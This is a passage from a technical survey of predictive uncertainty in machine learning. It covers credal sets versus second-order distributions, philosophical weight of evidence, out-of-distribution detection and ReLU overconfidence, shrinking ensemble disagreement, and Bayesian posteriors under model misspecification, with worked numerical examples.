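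The measures differ more on the two narrow beliefs. Variance and distance satisfy the shift axiom and give both beliefs the same value, while mutual information and pairwise divergence rise as the belief moves towards 1. The zero-one measure falls to zero because every θ from 0.6 to 1 leads to the same diagnosis, but someone who needs an accurate probability would still benefit from knowing θ. For this belief, Sale and colleagues' total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.2, and their epistemic part is positive, so the two parts add up to more than the total.

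Pairwise divergence is infinite for the two-point belief because each network gives probability 0 to the label that the other gives probability 1. Even without exact zeros, it is very sensitive to extreme probabilities. If two networks output 0.9 and 0.1, the pairwise divergence is 1.27 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If they output 0.999 and 0.001, the pairwise divergence rises to 4.97 bits, but the mutual information rises only to 0.99 bits.

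Gillis and Trappenberg explain that pairwise divergence is the sum of the mutual information and a reversed version of it, which swaps the mean and the plausible prediction in the KL divergence. Pairwise divergence is therefore never lower than the mutual information. They describe replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and always finite.

A later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), traces such differences to the choice of which model makes the prediction and the choice of what stands in for the unknown truth. Each can be a single chosen model, the average of all plausible models, or every plausible model in turn, which gives nine combinations. If every plausible model makes predictions and the average stands in for the truth, the epistemic part is the mutual information.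 If the average takes both roles, the epistemic part is always zero and all the entropy counts as aleatoric. Under this approach, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the model that makes the prediction, so a hospital that replaced a single network with an ensemble average would need a different split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### What a uniform belief leaves out

None of these measures can distinguish between two learners with the same Q, such as the person who knows the mint and the ignorant learner in the earlier example. Hofman and colleagues raise this as a general objection to representing ignorance by a uniform distribution.

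They add that a belief can be uniform about one quantity without being uniform about another. Suppose a classifier with a single weight w outputs 1/(1 + exp(−wx)) for an input x. An engineer who knows nothing about w could give it a uniform distribution between −10 and 10. At x = 1, Q then puts 78% of its mass on probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, as if the engineer had reason to think the label was predictable. At x = 0.1, every plausible probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73, as if the engineer knew that the label was noisy.

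Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, use a deck of cards to argue for representations beyond ordinary probability. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 from a standard deck, but an unknown deck may contain jokers or duplicates, or be missing cards. The example is a good reason not to rely on a single predictive distribution, but a weaker argument against Q, which can be narrow for the standard deck and wide for the unknown one. The mint example is the harder case because both people have the same Q.

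### The weight of evidence

Philosophers noticed long before machine learning that a probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), wrote that "not one number but two are requisite" to express a state of belief. The first is the probability, and the second depends on how much knowledge the probability is based on. In his examples of drawing beans from a bag, further experience is unlikely to change the estimated share of each colour after many draws, so the second number hardly matters.

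John Maynard Keynes called this second quantity the weight of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight when the proportions are known. He doubted that weight could always be measured and was unsure how much it should affect decisions.

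Karl Popper presented the same point as a paradox in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Before tossing a penny, a person might give heads a probability of one half. After a million tosses, about half of which land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half. The evidence is ideal, yet it seems irrelevant because it has not changed the probability. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence and used it to argue against the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

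A second-order distribution Q resolves part of the paradox. The million tosses make Q much narrower, which changes predictions about several tosses together but not about the next toss alone.

### Ellsberg's urns

Weight also seems to affect people's choices. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The other contains 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by naming a colour and drawing a ball of that colour. Many people do not care which colour they name, but prefer to draw from the urn with known contents.

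No single probability for red in the unknown urn can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must give red a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must give black a probability below 0.5 too, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

A second-order distribution Q doesn't help here, because its width doesn't change the expected value of a single bet. If every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally plausible, the mean is 50, and a bet on either colour has an expected value of $50.

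Theorists disagree about whether the preference is reasonable. Howard Raiffa pointed out in a 1961 reply that tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name gives a person exactly a 50% chance of winning with the unknown urn, whatever it contains. He saw this as a reason to treat the urns alike, but other theorists concluded that a rational person can have beliefs that no single probability describes.

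### Credal sets

A credal set represents such beliefs. It contains every probability distribution that the learner considers possible, and gives none more weight than another. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended using these sets to make decisions, and Hofman and colleagues call a learner that uses one a "Levi agent".

With two classes, a credal set is usually an interval of probabilities. The statistician Peter Walley gave a simple way to calculate one in 1996. Instead of a single Beta prior, the learner uses every Beta prior whose α and β add up to a fixed number s. After k diseased photographs out of n with the same features, the probability of disease lies between

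k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, the interval before any data runs from 0 to 1. After seven diseased photographs out of eight, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and after seventy out of eighty, from 0.854 to 0.878. Intervals can also distinguish the person who knows the mint, who has a precise probability of 0.5 for the next toss, from the ignorant learner, who has the whole interval from 0 to 1.

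Another way to build an interval is to take the lowest and highest outputs of an ensemble's members, as Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) do in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. For the five networks with outputs from 0.75 to 0.95, the interval would be [0.75, 0.95].

Writers on credal sets call the two kinds of uncertainty conflict and non-specificity. Conflict means randomness in the label, not disagreement between models, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. Non-specificity is the epistemic part and grows with the size of the credal set. For a list of possible labels without probabilities, Ralph Hartley's 1928 measure of non-specificity is the logarithm of the number of labels. A generalisation of this measure covers credal sets, and with two classes it equals the width of the probability interval, in bits.

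The total is usually the upper entropy, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set. For the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, this is the entropy at 0.7, or 0.881 bits. The non-specificity is 0.2 bits, which leaves 0.681 bits of conflict. For complete ignorance, where the interval runs from 0 to 1, the total is 1 bit, all of it non-specificity. If the learner knows that the probability is exactly 0.5, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is conflict.

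Researchers usually define credal sets as convex, so a set that contains the predictions 0 and 1 also contains everything between them, which is the interval for complete ignorance. Credal sets therefore give the contested two-point case and the uniform case the same maximal epistemic uncertainty, as the ignorance and weak spread axioms do together.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian who prefers precise probabilities can answer that the weight of evidence already shows in how far new evidence would move a belief. The philosopher James M. Joyce's *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) develops this idea. After Popper's million tosses, one more head would move the probability by only about 0.0000005, so the tosses have made the probability more stable without changing its value.

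This reply does not immediately distinguish the person who knows the mint from the ignorant learner, because both would react the same way to tosses of one coin. But they would react differently to evidence about other coins. Suppose ten coins from the same source all land heads about 90% of the time. The person who knows the mint would attribute this to luck and still give an eleventh coin a 50% chance of heads, while the ignorant learner would suspect that the source favours heads and give it a chance closer to 90%.

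To represent this difference, a Bayesian needs another distribution above Q, which describes what kinds of coin the source might produce. Manchingal and colleagues accept that such layered models can represent epistemic uncertainty, but object that they take a lot of computation in large problems. A critic can also raise the original objection against the new distribution, and adding more layers would only postpone it.

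Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence from its specificity, which is how far it singles out one answer over the alternatives. He thinks weight usually shows in the stability of a belief, but unspecific evidence calls for a set of probabilities, so precise probabilities are not enough. The Bayesian reply therefore uses only part of his account.

### Difficulties with credal sets

An engineer who uses credal sets must still choose a prior, which in Walley's method means choosing the number s. After seven diseased photographs out of eight, the interval is 0.7 to 0.9 with s = 2, but 0.778 to 0.889 with s = 1. If the engineer avoids the choice by allowing every value of s, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however many photographs the learner sees, so the learner can never learn anything.

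One badly trained network can also dominate an interval based on the lowest and highest outputs, because adding a network can widen the interval but never narrow it. If a sixth network joined the five above and output 0.3, the interval would grow from 0.75–0.95 to 0.3–0.95, while the average would fall only from 0.85 to 0.76.

Decisions can also become difficult. A cautious person might judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. This explains Ellsberg's pattern, because the lowest expected payoff is $50 for the known urn and $0 for the unknown one. But such a person would not pay even $1 for a bet on red or a bet on black from the unknown urn, although the two bets together guarantee $100. Less cautious rules can leave the person with no preference between two actions.

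The split into conflict and non-specificity is not settled either. A popular alternative uses the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part and the gap between the lowest and highest as the epistemic part. For the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, this gives 0.469 bits of aleatoric and 0.412 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic share is 47%, compared with 23% when non-specificity is the epistemic part.

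Hofman and colleagues report that the upper entropy and the generalised Hartley measure are well justified on their own, but the parts obtained by subtraction lack most of the desirable properties. For example, the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 has an upper entropy of 1 bit, and the generalised Hartley measure gives it a non-specificity of 0.2 bits. Subtraction leaves 0.8 bits of conflict as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, although every distribution in the set has an entropy of at least 0.971 bits. Hofman and colleagues propose reporting a lower and an upper limit for the aleatoric part instead, which would be 0.971 and 1 bit here.

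Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) compared measures of this kind in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They found that measures with a better theoretical justification also tended to perform better in experiments, but dividing total uncertainty into sensible aleatoric and epistemic parts remained difficult. They also proposed a new split, but Wimmer and colleagues note that its epistemic part can be twice as high as its aleatoric part, so the two do not share a scale.

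The choice between second-order distributions and credal sets may matter less for some practical tasks than this debate suggests. When *probly* compared methods that let an image classifier decline its most uncertain cases, the best methods included some that used each representation. The way the researchers built the ensemble seemed to matter more than the way they represented its uncertainty.

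## Inputs unlike the training data

A learner builds Q from its training data, so Q need not change when the classifier receives a different kind of input. Whether Q changes depends on the network, the training method and the kind of distribution shift.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose an engineer trains a network to label photographs "healthy" or "diabetic retinopathy" at a clinic where 27% of patients have the disease. The cases it meets later could differ in four ways:

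- Changed inputs: the clinic buys a camera that takes darker photographs. The pixels change, but a doctor would still give each eye the same label.
- Changed class frequencies: the clinic begins to screen the general public, of whom 5% have the disease. Diseased eyes look the same as before, but there are fewer of them.
- A changed link between input and label: the clinic decides to count disease from grade 2 instead of grade 1. The photographs stay the same, but those with grade 1 now belong to the healthy class.
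- A new class: a patient arrives with a detached retina, which matches neither label.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labels stay the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. A classifier always misclassifies an input from a new class, because softmax divides all the probability among the existing labels.

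Confidence can err in both directions under shift, as the change in class frequencies shows. If the network was calibrated at the first clinic, and each class looks the same in the new population, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of disease = old odds × (0.05/0.95) / (0.27/0.73) = old odds × 0.142

An output of 0.9 should therefore fall to 0.56, so the network is overconfident about that patient. An output of 0.3 should fall to 0.06, so the network is underconfident when it labels that eye "healthy" with a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.94. An engineer who knows both frequencies can correct every output with this formula, but nobody can tell from a single photograph that the outputs need correcting.

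Measures of how unusual a photograph looks cannot detect the new grading rule either, because the photographs have not changed. To detect it, someone has to compare the classifier's predictions with new labels.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

For changed inputs, there is a proof that confidence can approach 1 where the network has seen no data at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Their argument has four steps:

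1. For a given input, each ReLU is either on and passes its number through, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually enters one region and stays there.
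3. In that last region, the score for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α − 1. The probability of the leading class is 0.5 at α = 2, 0.982 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20.

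The result holds for every direction except those in which two classes have exactly the same slope, and these exceptions have zero volume. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical vectors v in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this assumption failing in a normally trained network. The theorem applies to networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

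A more important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It applies more closely to a classifier that receives raw sensor readings with no fixed maximum.

The problem remains after recalibration. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the lead in the example, so the probability reaches 0.9999 at α = 38 instead of 20. The problem comes from the architecture, since radial basis function networks become less confident far from the training data. Their scores are weighted sums of exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where the xᵢ are training inputs. Far from the data, every term approaches zero, so the scores become nearly equal and each of K classes receives a probability close to 1/K.

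Later work changed the conclusion by adding uncertainty about the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the weights a Gaussian distribution. With two classes, the averaged prediction is approximately

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

where m is the mean of the lead and v its variance. Along a ray, both m and the standard deviation √v grow in proportion to α, so their ratio settles at a constant and the confidence stays below 1. Uncertainty about the last layer's weights is enough for this.

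The limit may still be very high. If the lead grows by 0.5 for each unit of α and its standard deviation by 1, the confidence tends to 0.69. If the standard deviation grows by only 0.1, the confidence tends to 0.9997. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds a random function whose variance grows with the cube of α. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the class probabilities become equal far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that confidence also falls with distance for a classifier combined with a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

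### A separate category for unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue that a mismatch between training and test data deserves its own category, which they call distributional uncertainty. They add a layer to the usual Bayesian average:

P(y|x, D) = ∫∫ P(y|θ) p(θ|x, h) p(h|D) dθ dh

P(y|θ) represents noise in the label, p(θ|x, h) represents distributional uncertainty, and p(h|D) represents uncertainty about the weights h. Malinin and Gales call uncertainty about the weights "model uncertainty", but it is epistemic in the terminology used here and is unrelated to misspecification. Jiménez and colleagues list distributional uncertainty as one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty.

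A prior network outputs p(θ|x, h) directly, as a Dirichlet distribution. Evidential networks have the same kind of output, but a prior network also trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs. For each familiar image, the loss pulls the Dirichlet towards a narrow target around the correct label. For each unfamiliar image, the target is flat, with every parameter equal to 1:

loss = average KL(narrow target ‖ output) + average KL(flat target ‖ output)

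These targets supply the information about width that class labels lack. However, the engineer chooses how narrow the narrow target is, so the width does not measure how much evidence supports a prediction. The engineer also has to find or generate the unfamiliar images, and the network may respond differently to other kinds. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown.

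Differential entropy, −∫ q(θ) ln q(θ) dθ, measures the width of a Dirichlet distribution with density q. With two classes, it is 0 nats for the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), and −2.73 nats for Beta(500, 500). It is highest for the uniform distribution, so it measures ignorance rather than disagreement.

In one experiment, a small prior network was trained on three clusters of points, one for each class. When the clusters overlapped, the entropy of the averaged prediction was high both in the overlap and far from the data. Differential entropy was low throughout the training region and high outside it. Its performance also degraded much less than that of entropy when strong noise was added to images of handwritten digits. These experiments used a single setting of the weights, so they tested the separation of noise from distributional uncertainty but left out p(h|D).

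### Distance and density

Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Most of these methods use the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, instead of raw pixels. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class c:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the nearest class average has d = 1 if the difference is in the first feature, but d = 16 if it is in the second.

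Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2023, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training. It uses low density under these distributions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Its training method also discourages the network from giving very different inputs the same features. Each prediction takes one run of one network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate this and similar distance-based methods among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

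The main weakness of using a network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs is that the network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Nothing in training rewarded separating dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than chance. For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved detection, but the best choice for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

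Knowing the exact density of the training inputs would not always be enough to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The values −2 and 2 have equal density under the training distribution, but an input of 2 is far more likely than −2 to be new.

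*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also disputes the common assumption that epistemic uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data. A program that has learned the rule for even numbers can correctly classify a million-digit number far from any training example. Distance matters when it is unclear whether the learned pattern still holds.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

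An ensemble might detect unfamiliar inputs without a measure of distance, because networks that agree on the training data can differ elsewhere. But the ReLU result shows that this can be unreliable. Far along a ray, each network gives one class a probability close to 1, so the average noise tends to zero. At the same distance, five networks with two classes can then split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, with a mutual information of 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits.

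Some evidence suggests that disagreement rises on unfamiliar material. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found more disagreement on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text. They also found that disagreement depends on how hard the next piece of text is to predict, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

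In other settings, ensemble members barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained networks for graph data had different weights but computed nearly the same function. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that an ensemble whose members differ only in the randomness of training captures the uncertainty from that randomness. This seemed to be most of the epistemic uncertainty in the paper's experiments, but such an ensemble does not show how predictions would change with different training examples.

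Adding more of the same kind of training data can make a classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it performed much like a single network. In Young's example, by contrast, a million labels at X = 0 did not change the uncertainty at X = 1. Young's learner has a separate unknown for X = 1, whereas a linear layer uses the same weights for every input. Whether disagreement remains on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the model class as well as the data.

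### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, even though extra weights offer more ways to fit the same data and might be expected to increase disagreement. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. On the digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew.

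On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers expected it to peak. For these networks, it was lower on photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than on familiar images. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore have been worse than guessing. The same reversal appeared for small networks trained on many images, and the researchers could not explain it.

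Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble that has already averaged its members. If four networks output 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and we average them in pairs of 0.9 and 0.1, both pairs output 0.5 and the mutual information falls from 0.531 bits to zero. In general,

I(Y; network) = I(Y; group) + I(Y; network | group)

As the groups grow, their averages all approach the mean of Q, so the disagreement between groups vanishes and only the disagreement within them remains. Kirsch proves this for actual groups of networks.

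For a single wide network, the explanation is still a hypothesis. In support of it, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier by switching off different weights, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. But Kirsch notes that other explanations could fit the results. There may be a connection to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where training leads to the same function from any random starting weights under certain conditions.

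A collapse in the estimates need not harm detection. When Kirsch widened the digit classifiers, their mutual information fell, but they became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothes. Detection depends on how the inputs rank by mutual information. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.01 bits for all digits and from 0.3 to 0.05 bits for all clothes, for example, the clothes would still rank above the digits. But a fixed threshold of 0.2 bits would now miss all the clothes.

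*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a loss that creates conflict between the members of an ensemble. In small networks, the loss restored the expected behaviour, so that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell with more data and rose with model size. The paper leaves open why the loss worked and whether it would work in larger networks.

Part of the collapse is arithmetic, because a small ensemble of very confident networks cannot have a large epistemic share of total entropy. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show this in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. They trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes improved.

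Suppose five networks give "diseased" an average probability of 0.002. With two classes, the epistemic share is largest when four of them output 0 and the fifth outputs 0.01. The total entropy is then 0.0208 bits and the average noise is 0.0162 bits, so the epistemic share is only 22%. With fifty networks, 49 could output 0 and one could output 0.1, which would give the same total entropy but an epistemic share of 55%. This limit matters only when the average noise is below 1/N bits for N networks, and Christensen and colleagues do not consider it the only cause of the collapse.

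Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement also shrinks in larger language models, but slowly. They measure it by how much combining the members' predictions lowers the log loss:

average loss of members − noise = disagreement + (loss of combined prediction − noise)

Making the models in one family ten times larger reduced disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, although this share depends on an uncertain estimate of the noise. Christensen and colleagues' result is compatible with this because they divide disagreement by the total predicted entropy, which includes the estimated noise.

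### Being far and being unsure

Li and colleagues object to any use of a classifier trained only on familiar inputs to detect unfamiliar ones. An input's label can be certain or uncertain whether or not the input comes from a different distribution.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, such as a keyboard beside a mouse, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much less confident about these photographs than about others, although both kinds came from the training distribution. But their uncertainty about pictures of striped textures, which do not belong to ImageNet, looked the same as for ordinary ImageNet images.

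Adding an "unknown" class helps only if the engineer can guess what inputs will arrive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It put bottles and cans in the unknown class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also make it less accurate when only the appearance of the images changes, for example because a clinic has bought a new camera. In their tests, this training reduced accuracy on such images by more than 10%.

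People who use unfamiliarity as a warning sign can accept the distinction. Hein and colleagues had argued earlier that an unfamiliar input should prompt a car to use other sensors, or a clinic to ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. Such a warning is meant to identify untested scores. If a hospital has checked calibration only on photographs from its old camera, it hasn't tested whether a confidence of 0.99 is reliable on a very different photograph, even if the label turns out to be obvious.

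On this view, the striped textures are a good reason not to use confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a weaker reason to abandon detection based on distance. The dogs that resembled cats are a harder case to answer, because distance failed on them too. Some reported failures also come from flaws in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images, and that correcting this raised detection from worse than chance to well above it. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' objection, not as a rebuttal.

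An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and the alarm flags 80 of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. Doctors would have to check 575 photographs, only 14% of them unfamiliar, and would not check the other 20 unfamiliar photographs.

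## When the model class cannot represent the truth

If no model in its class matches the true label distribution, a classifier can be wrong about familiar inputs no matter how much training data it has. The logistic regression for the staircase light is an example. Bayesian learning does not reveal this kind of error, because Bayes' rule compares the models in the class only with each other.

### How the posterior settles on the wrong model

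As before, let b be the best model in the class, and let h be any other model in it. After n training examples,

ln [p(h|D) / p(b|D)] = ln [p(h) / p(b)] + Σᵢ ln [h(yᵢ|xᵢ) / b(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first term on the right comes from the prior and stays fixed. The sum is on average −n times the difference between the two models' losses, so the odds in favour of b grow exponentially with n. The true distribution p* affects the result only through this difference. Adding 0.1 nats per example to both models' losses would leave the posterior odds unchanged.

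In the earlier clinic example, retinal disease affects 90% of patients with long-standing diabetes and 50% of recent cases. The two groups are equally common, but the best model in the class gives every patient a probability of 0.7. Giving everyone 0.8 instead would raise the average loss by only 0.028 nats. But if 700 of 1,000 patients have the disease, then with a flat prior the posterior density is about 1.7 trillion times as high at 0.7 as at 0.8.

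The table shows how Q changes with more patients, if 70% of each sample have the disease. The last column gives the regret of the averaged prediction for patients with long-standing diabetes.

| Patients | Mean of Q | Standard deviation of Q | Mutual information (nats) | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.117 |
| 100,000 | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.116 |

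After 1,000 patients, the disagreement has almost vanished, but the true frequency of 0.9 lies about 14 standard deviations from the mean of Q. More data narrow Q around 0.7 without changing the error.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proves that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of parameter values even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that it concentrates near the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and how fast. Their theorem requires that the prior put enough weight near that model and that the model class not be too complex. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves related results without the usual smoothness assumptions when the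 log-likelihood is concave, as it is for logistic regression. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that the variational approximation to the posterior also centres on the closest model.

The width of Q can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about b. Suppose a hospital photographs both eyes of 500 patients, and the two eyes always have the same diagnosis. A model that treats the 1,000 photographs as independent gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 for a frequency near 0.7, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across samples of 500 patients would be 0.020. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that Bayesian credible sets are not valid confidence sets when the model is wrong. Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that the correct variance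 is D⁻¹VD⁻¹, where D is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and V is the variance of its slope. The posterior variance instead approaches D⁻¹. The two variances are equal if V = D, as in a correct model, but V is twice D for the paired eyes.

### When the posterior does not settle

The closest model may not be unique. Suppose a coin is fair, but the class contains only two models, which give heads a probability of 0.3 and 0.7. The models are equally wrong. With equal priors, the odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3) raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, they are more than 10³⁶ to 1. A later run of tails can reverse the odds, and with unlimited tosses they reverse repeatedly. Berk's paper includes an example where the posterior never converges, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which it converges to a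 single point.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure in a more ordinary problem, where the closest model was unique and had substantial prior weight. They fitted linear models that assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half of the data points had noise around zero and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The best model was a flat line, yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex models that predicted badly. Giving each data point less influence on the posterior largely fixed the problem. They did not prove the failure mathematically, but cite a proof by Grünwald and Langford for a more artificial classification problem. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where posterior concentration needs stronger assumptions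 than usual.

In such cases the plausible models may keep disagreeing. Their average can have a lower log loss than b, because an average of models can fall outside the class. Lasting disagreement can therefore be a sign that the class is wrong, but eventual agreement is not evidence that the class is right.

### Aleatoric or epistemic

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining error is aleatoric or epistemic. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* traces the dispute to the word "irreducible". Some researchers call the error aleatoric because no amount of data can remove it while the model class stays fixed. Others call it epistemic because an engineer can learn to use a better class. Anyone who requires all epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the sample grows to infinity must call this error aleatoric.

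In the clinic, the best model has an average loss of 0.611 nats, of which 0.509 are noise and 0.102 are model error. If all 0.611 nats count as aleatoric, an engineer can lower the "aleatoric" uncertainty by letting the model use the duration of each patient's diabetes, which the hospital had already recorded. It seems odd to attribute that reduction to the randomness of the disease. But a hospital that must use an approved program unchanged cannot reduce the 0.102 nats, so for its purposes they behave like noise.

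The model's output of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 nats for every patient, but its expected loss is 0.441 nats for patients with long-standing diabetes and 0.780 nats for recent cases. Conditional entropy therefore gives the wrong value for both groups, even if "aleatoric" means the loss of the best model in the class. It equals the expected loss only when averaged over all patients.

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, find that most work either assumes that the model class contains the truth or overlooks the possibility that it does not. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the error from a misspecified class as epistemic, but assumes for the rest of the book that it is zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that this error is hard to include because a learner would have to express uncertainty about which of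 many candidate classes is right, which they consider infeasible in practice. They also note that any inference from data needs some assumptions.

### Splitting the loss into bias and variance

Jiménez and colleagues avoid relying on a single Q by averaging over possible training sets and training runs, as described earlier. For any strictly proper loss, the expected loss at an input x is

average of L(p̂) = H(p*) + D(p*, p̄) + average of D(p̄, p̂)

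Here D is the divergence associated with the loss. The three terms are the true entropy, the generalised bias and the generalised variance. The distribution p̄ is the one with the smallest average divergence to the trained models' predictions.

For log loss, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and we find p̄ by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. This makes ln p̄ₖ larger than the average of ln p̂ₖ by the same constant c for every class k. For any distribution r, it follows that

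average of KL(r ‖ p̂) = KL(r ‖ p̄) + c

Setting r = p̄ shows that c is the variance term. Setting r = p* and adding the entropy H(p*) then gives the identity.

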